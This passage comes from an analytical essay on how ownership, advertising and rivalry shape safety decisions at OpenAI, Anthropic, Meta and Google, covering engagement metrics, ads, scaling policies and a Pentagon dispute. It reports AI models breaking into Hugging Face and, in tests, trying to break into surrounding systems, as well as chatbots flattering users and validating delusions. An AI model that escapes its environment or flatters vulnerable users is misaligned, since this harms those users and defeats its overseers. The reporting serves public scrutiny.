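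OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more use was always good. It worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company's usage figures could rise partly because unhappy people were spending more time with its product.

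Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with the chatbot before taking his life, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which add the most to time spent.

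Individual cases cannot show how common such harm is. OpenAI later analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been unwell even without a chatbot, but a small effect on them would still matter.

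GPT-5, which became OpenAI's default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. The company also added break reminders and alerts for parents. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

Some users found the new model cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users also gained a choice of personalities.

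The episode is good evidence of product-market pressure on a decision about users' welfare. Management made the chatbot safer, saw signs that customers liked it less, and responded by setting the 5% usage goal. But OpenAI could have reached that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, and the memo contained other goals that may have protected users. There is no report that the nonprofit's directors objected to the goal or approved it.

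In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from users who were attached to it. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day by then, so removing it had little effect on overall usage.

### From weekly users to revenue

On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, a strong competitor to OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted to put more resources into ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) added that he would also delay work on AI agents.

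Altman also wanted "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism took this to mean that OpenAI would chase engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, because user feedback can also reveal wrong answers and broken features. But this kind of data had misled OpenAI in April.

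OpenAI delayed advertising to keep customers from leaving for Google, putting off revenue that would have pleased investors. But it announced its advertising plans less than seven weeks later, on January 16, 2026.

OpenAI still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It passed a billion by August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and had 1.2 billion by October. The board did question management during this period, but over money. A Wall Street Journal story listed by Ben's Bites reported that directors and the finance chief had doubts about spending so much on data centers while growth was slowing.

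On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's leading metric, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). This metric is today's value of the company's expected future income, with more distant income counting for less. Brockman described weekly users as a proxy that still needed another step to become revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting.

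In principle, exploiting users lowers a company's discounted revenue. Suppose a flattering feature earns an extra $100 million after six months but drives away customers worth $150 million after two years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the gain is worth about $95 million today and the loss about $124 million, so the feature reduces discounted revenue. But Brockman also told staff that two years is a very long time in AI and that most projects should aim for results sooner, such as within six months. A team that looked only six months ahead would not count the lost customers.

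OpenAI's planned public listing has already changed what its managers measure, which is direct evidence of capital-market pressure on a mission-governed developer. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brockman's warning that a public company's metrics face more scrutiny. Brockman told employees to welcome pressure that encourages a disciplined business but to resist pressure that gets "in the way of the mission".

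The new metric could weaken the incentive to keep free users talking. Only about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription, and long conversations with the rest use OpenAI's computing power without bringing in subscription revenue. Advertising changes this because it lets the company earn money from the other 1.1 billion.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced advertisements for adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month plan. The advertisements would appear, clearly labeled, below the chatbot's answers. OpenAI promised that they would not influence the answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would keep advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

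OpenAI's promise about time covers only one metric. A company can raise the number of people who return each day without lengthening their conversations, and OpenAI's October 2025 target was for daily users. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law and policy, offered a cynical reading in which OpenAI would pursue retention first and then revenue per user. That strategy would be consistent with the promise, though OpenAI also said that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

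By August 31, 2026, the advertising business was bringing in revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It reached 89 countries in October, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported a pace of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Holiday shopping may explain much of that increase.

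OpenAI has promised investors far more. Axios (2026) reported that it expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, which would require revenue to grow about two and a half times every year. Advertising revenue can be broken down as

users × conversations per user × advertisements per conversation × revenue per advertisement

and OpenAI can raise any of the four. At a pace of $3 billion a year, it earns about $2.50 from each weekly user. With the same number of users, $100 billion would mean about $83 from each. Better targeting could supply part of that, but it would be surprising if nobody at the company also tried to increase the number of conversations.

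The way advertisers pay weakens this incentive somewhat. In most campaigns, they pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, so chatting that leads to neither earns OpenAI nothing. But each additional conversation is another chance to show an advertisement that somebody clicks. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company also began testing "Sponsored Agents", which are business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. The sponsoring business has an interest in how persuasive its chatbot is.

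There is no public evidence that advertising has made ChatGPT's answers worse. OpenAI said in March, a few weeks after its first tests began, that they had not affected its own measures of consumers' trust, but any effect might take years to appear. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that commercial pressure could weaken the early safeguards, as she believed had happened at Facebook, according to Communicate. The safeguards have not obviously weakened so far. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes checks that help keep advertisements out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people, but these checks do not affect how agreeable the chatbot is.

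Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, announced the advertising plan. Simo had sat on OpenAI's board before joining its management in 2025 and had earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday. The Foundation is not known to have objected to the advertisements. It might have had no reason to, because OpenAI argues that they serve the mission by paying for free access to AI, and a director could sincerely agree. The board of a charity that wants AI to benefit everyone can see a billion users as success, so a public mission doesn't necessarily make directors suspicious of growth.

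### Anthropic's promise about Claude

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and that advertisers would not influence Claude's replies or place products in them.

Anthropic argued that advertising would give an assistant an incentive beyond helping the user. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with advertising has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the most likely cause. Anthropic thought that even separate, clearly labeled advertisements would encourage a company to increase how long people spend with its chatbot and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one that solves the problem and increases neither. It also argued that advertising tends to expand once a company includes it in revenue targets.

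This is a clearer rejection of engagement metrics than anything OpenAI has published, but it is only a company policy. Anthropic said it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the approach. The announcement did not mention Anthropic's trust, and management could drop the promise unless the board objected.

The promise also costs Anthropic little to keep, so an owner who cared only about profit might well make it too. The company earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and it has done especially well with customers who use Claude to write software. If Claude attracted as much advertising as ChatGPT did after Cyber Monday, the extra $3 billion a year would add only about 4% to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. Advertisements could also put off businesses that want to trust Claude with confidential work.

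Selling to businesses creates other incentives. Many business customers pay by volume, so Anthropic earns more when Claude writes longer replies or needs several attempts to fix a bug. A software company can compare Claude's bill and results with a rival's, which limits how far a developer can take this, but a lonely person talking to a chatbot has no such comparison to make. Business customers also care about benchmark scores, so Anthropic has reason to optimize those. Its business model therefore removes much of the pressure to optimize engagement, but not the pressure to optimize other metrics.

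Some of Anthropic's restraint predates its customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that the company had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. The founders and their researchers were evidently already worried about flattery, although Claude was not yet on sale and the trust had not yet chosen a director. The test did not remove the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann found that Anthropic's models also leaned toward agreeing with users.

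### Meta's founder and engagement

Zuckerberg's record is the best test of the idea that a company will stop chasing engagement once investors can't force it to. Because no binding mission constrains him either, his decisions come close to showing what an insulated owner freely chooses.

Mark Zuckerberg has sometimes chosen less engagement. In January 2018 he announced that Facebook's news feed would favor posts from friends and family, and warned that people would spend less time on the site. The share price fell by more than 4% in a day, a risk that might have deterred a chief executive who feared dismissal. Weeks later he told investors that recent changes had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

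But Facebook replaced the time-spent metric with another proxy, which gave points for comments, reactions and shares. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the new system rewarded outrage and that Facebook's own researchers had warned about it. Although investors had no power to force his decision, Zuckerberg resisted some of the researchers' proposed fixes because he worried that people would interact less.

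In a lawsuit, Massachusetts alleges that in 2020 Zuckerberg himself rejected a ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to court papers that became public in November 2023, several executives supported the ban out of concern for young users, but Zuckerberg pointed to demand for the filters and said he had seen no data that they caused harm. These are a plaintiff's allegations, with quotations the state selected, but they place the decision with the controlling owner.

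Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Two people also told Reuters that Zuckerberg had criticized managers for being too cautious in releasing AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character or act as a friend, and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

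Competition seems to have been on Mark Zuckerberg's mind. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that he had told employees he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on AI chatbots. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertisements. The next month it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

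Investors still reward Meta for growth, and most of Zuckerberg's wealth is in its shares, so he always had a financial stake in his choices. But he could accept a lower share price without losing control, as he did in 2018. His record shows that an insulated owner is free either to give up engagement or to insist on it. It doesn't show whether a binding mission would have changed his decisions, because Meta also earns nearly all its revenue from advertising.

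### Ownership or business model

An advertising company does not necessarily put advertisements in its chatbot. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, and two days later OpenAI announced advertisements in its own chatbot (Fortune, 2026). Google has no binding mission, but its search profits could pay for a chatbot without advertisements, so financial slack explains this difference better than mission does.

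| Developer | Ownership | Binding mission | Main revenue | Conduct on engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Foundation control | Yes | Subscriptions and business sales, with growing advertising | Set a target for daily users, then added advertisements; also made its models less validating |
| Anthropic | Trust and founder control | Yes | Businesses and subscriptions | Promised no advertisements and criticized engagement metrics |
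| Meta | Founder control | No | Advertising | Repeatedly favored engagement, with some exceptions |
| Google | Founder control | No | Advertising, mostly in search | Had no plans for advertisements in Gemini as of January 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have broadly similar ownership but behaved differently, so insulated ownership and a mission cannot be enough to keep a company from seeking engagement. The difference is more consistent with their sources of revenue. OpenAI has more than a billion users who pay nothing, while most of Anthropic's customers pay for work they can check. No foundation, trust or board in these cases is known to have stopped a company from pursuing engagement.

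This is still weak evidence about causes. All five leading frontier developers have some insulation from investors, so none with ordinary owners is available for comparison. The four in the table also differ in their founders, products, age and wealth. Anthropic's restraint could come from its trust, its founders' views or its business customers, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

Adjusting for business model wouldn't solve the problem, because owners help choose the business model. Suppose Anthropic's founders sold mainly to businesses because they disliked what advertising does to consumer products. Their mission would then have reduced engagement seeking by shaping the business model. But a researcher who compared Anthropic only with other companies that sell to businesses would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the mission had no effect.

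Outside pressure can matter more than foundation ownership or founder control. Character.AI, a venture-backed company whose users talk to fictional characters, had neither to shield it from investors, yet it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 after families sued it over harm to their children. This meant giving up some engagement, though the loss was bearable because minors, according to the company, made up less than 10% of its users.

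OpenAI may soon provide a better test. If its advertising grows as planned, a mission-governed developer will depend on the same kind of revenue as Meta, while the Foundation keeps its powers. OpenAI introduced advertisements in different countries at different times, and subscribers to its more expensive plans don't see them. Outside researchers could therefore look for changes in ChatGPT's responses to people who see advertisements by sending the same questions from free and paid accounts, in countries with and without advertisements, and comparing how often it flatters users or suggests another topic when they seem to have finished.

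That comparison would miss any change OpenAI made to every version of ChatGPT at once. Detecting such a change would require records from before advertising began, including old A/B tests and the weight that training gave to users' approval. The most informative record would be of a feature that raised advertising revenue but harmed users in tests. If the Foundation's directors learned of it and blocked it despite losing substantial revenue, that would be the first good evidence that a mission can prevail when it conflicts with the business model.

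## How developers treated safety limits when rivals moved ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back powerful models on safety grounds, usually for weeks or months. Both have also written into their safety policies that they may take fewer precautions if rivals do, although investors could not have outvoted the bodies that control the two companies.

### Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first widely used chatbot.

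*Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), part of a profile of Anthropic, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei compared the decision whether to hold Claude back to a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains by releasing early whether or not its rivals wait, but all may end up worse off than if they had all waited. "I don't want us to be in this impossible prisoner's dilemma," he said. He has also called holding Claude back a "one-off", which suggests he did not expect Anthropic to do the same whenever it got ahead.

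Anthropic's founders and managers were responsible for this restraint. The trust had not yet chosen a director, so it cannot have been the cause. The delay also gained little time, because OpenAI started the race to build chatbots a few months later.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to a preview of Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic wanted them to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. A safer version followed in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative".

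The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release of Mythos, which would make it a rare case of a developer's controlling body helping to bring about restraint. But they only encouraged it, and Anthropic's managers may have wanted a limited release anyway. A limited release is also a smaller commercial sacrifice than keeping a model secret, since the company can still sell to some customers and show everyone else that it has the strongest model.

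### OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused only part of the work on its Astra model, some of it over cyber risk, as reported, and some for another reason. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks to make its research computers more secure.

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

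OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. The company also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. For every $100 million spent on computing for those models, OpenAI would spend about $20 million on monitoring, which a less careful rival could put into a stronger model.

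OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating but judged its safeguards good enough for release. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the delay from that of its other safety work.

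OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. It accepted that this would prevent some legitimate security work by businesses and government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company therefore gave up some speed and some usefulness to customers.

OpenAI's managers appear to have started the pause in response to the attack and their own tests. They did not mention the OpenAI Foundation or its safety committee in any of the three announcements. The committee's two known requests for delays came before the pause.

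Competitive pressure may also have been weaker than usual, because Anthropic had paused some of its own training by early September while it improved security. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks after a serious incident, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

OpenAI was also reorganizing the staff who assess such dangers. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team but confirmed that separate leaders handle cyber, biological and self-improvement risks and report to its head of safety.

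### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it later used to pause work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier of AI.

OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment of its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which is easy to meet if it means more protective than the careless rival's.

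Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and also quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The danger is that one careless company could lower the standard for all the others.

This could happen even if everyone follows the conditions. Suppose one poorly protected model gives criminals a 10% chance of carrying out a severe attack each year. A second such model raises the chance only to 11%, because most criminals could already use the first. The second developer can argue that removing its safeguards adds just one percentage point. Once both developers have removed their safeguards, neither can lower the risk by more than one point on its own, although restoring both sets would eliminate the whole 11%.

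OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. If it did, the Foundation's safety committee could still halt the release.

OpenAI's directors must ignore investors' returns in safety decisions, but this rule offers little protection against competitive pressure. A director who isn't thinking about money could still support weaker safeguards because they believe the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of a more reckless rival.

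### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This was the strongest promise of restraint either company had made.

Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

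In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic cites a collective action problem as the reason for loosening its promise. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it loosened the promise before facing the pressure it feared.

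Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The policy still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The last row follows from what the other rows leave out, and the policy does not state it.

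| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
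| A competitor with weak safeguards is close to Anthropic or ahead of it | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promises are strongest when it has a safe lead or all its competitors are careful, and weakest in a close race against a careless company, when competitive pressure is greatest.

The case for this design is reasonable. A promise that forces the most careful developer to stop competing could make the world less safe, and a company that expects to break a promise should not leave it in its written policy. The case would be stronger if Anthropic had said how far ahead a careless rival must be, or how much safety research it would lose by waiting a month.

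Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can also change the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, although it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it fails to meet them. Another critic, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF*, sees the change as part of a longer retreat. The critic says Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but later released models that the company described as frontier models.

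The flexibility also makes a pledge to pause less credible to rivals, who can count on it only if the developer will keep it even when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage. In the formal race model discussed earlier, the safer outcome lasted only if the leader's commitment was binding.

Anthropic's board had to approve the new policy in consultation with the trust, and a board member defended it publicly, according to Semafor. No investor is known to have asked for the change. This is the clearest evidence that competitive pressure can affect a well-insulated developer, but it is not proof. A pause would also have cost Anthropic revenue, and a company may prefer to blame its rivals for such a decision.

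Version 3.0 did give the trust one new role. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve Anthropic's risk reports by themselves. But if they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already create much of the danger, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report, so the trustees can object. However, the board can change this rule after consulting the trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had been revised four more times by July 8, 2026, and still had an appendix on competitors.

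### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to the danger it considered most urgent, AI that speeds up AI research. One of the policy's thresholds is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the increase. On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explained that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

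Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it publicly estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterward, which is a good reason to act on forecasts.

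Anthropic is not known to have paused anything in response. It said it was still evaluating what the decision meant and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company went ahead with its listing.

The policy calls for other measures at this point. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, deeper tests of its models' goals, and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures could be valuable, but they add safeguards alongside faster research without requiring it to slow down.

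Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead did not obviously apply either. The promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and Anthropic has not claimed such a lead.

Anthropic also has a strong business reason to continue. Mowshowitz concluded from its registration statement that its business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic is therefore pursuing the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

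### The Pentagon as a customer

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an insulated developer would refuse a customer far more powerful than an ordinary one. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, so it asked Anthropic to drop a contractual ban on using the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

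Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can also discourage defense contractors and other customers from using its products.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a larger threat because it could also drive away other buyers. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts, even if the company won in court.

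Anthropic's rivals were willing to supply the Pentagon. Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Anthropic's refusal applied only to Claude and could not restrict how the military used other companies' models.

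The courts have so far disagreed about the government's response.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | A federal judge | Issued a temporary injunction against the Pentagon, according to Dubach, in *Two Anthropics* |
| August | A federal district court | Largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech |
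| September | A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the supply-chain designation |

By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Amodei and his managers led the refusal. Anthropic's ownership may have helped them, since investors who preferred a compromise could not have replaced most of the board, but the trust is not known to have intervened. The company's strong sales to businesses probably mattered at least as much, because a developer that earned half its revenue from the government would have found the same principle much harder to defend under any form of ownership.

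### Why changing the owner does little about rivals

Even if OpenAI were as insulated as a company can be, Google, xAI and Chinese developers would still set their own pace. In Gan's model, described earlier, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of a rule holding all three developers to the same limit.

Changing every owner might help more, but careful owners could still race if each thought the others were careless. To avoid that, they would need a way to check on one another and some confidence that nobody would break an agreement. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who work under very different kinds of owner, have both suggested that no company can slow AI development by itself without help from regulators.

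### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The public argument intensified in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

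On September 12, Amodei called for slower AI development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman and Musk were among those who agreed.

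Amodei made one commitment that did not depend on rivals. Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The rest of Amodei's plan relies on cooperation, and Mowshowitz read Anthropic's registration statement as confirming that the company will not slow down alone.

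Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety, and to delay if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all of them have contained catastrophic risk. It can rarely get such evidence now because developers keep most of their safety work private. Trusted outside evaluators could provide it if they worked at every leading developer, and Anthropic's promise would then apply. One important competitor could prevent this by keeping evaluators out.

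Amodei also proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, with government help. He thought the most feasible agreement with rival countries would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties limited missiles without removing either side's ability to deter an attack.

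A chief executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that pressure to accelerate remained. The White House did not want to lose ground to China, and Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. OpenAI did say that it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That removed one source of pressure for a few months, but delaying a listing does not in itself slow training.

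### What shared rules could do

If the law required every developer to test a dangerous model for three months, a company that did so would not lose time to rivals subject to the same law. OpenAI would also have less reason to use its clause about careless competitors, because releasing such a model without safeguards would be illegal.

Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord covers the owners of all five leading American developers, which no change to a single company's charter could do. But the reported commitments concern internal oversight and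 do not limit how fast each company may develop AI.

Congress could make rules binding. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on race pressure |
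| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Limited, unless the regulator often blocks models |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Developers could not gain by skipping safety work needed for approval, but could still race internally |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could slow the race itself |

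The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing race pressure directly, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Developers could replace their best models several times before the act took full effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Critics often object that such rules would protect the companies already in front. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve its own interests. Leading developers do have something to gain. If audits and reports cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace but half that of a start-up earning $100 million. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also resemble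 a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but agreeing on a common pace raises a harder legal question than improving one's own safeguards.

How serious this problem is depends on the details of the rule. Monitoring that uses 20% of the monitored computing power is a similar proportional burden for large and small developers. A limit on how quickly each company may improve would keep followers behind the leader, whereas a limit on the most dangerous capabilities would bind the leader first and let others catch up. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Lawmakers could do this by applying the strictest rules only to developers whose models pass a capability threshold, though those rules would also apply to a small company that built an equally dangerous model.
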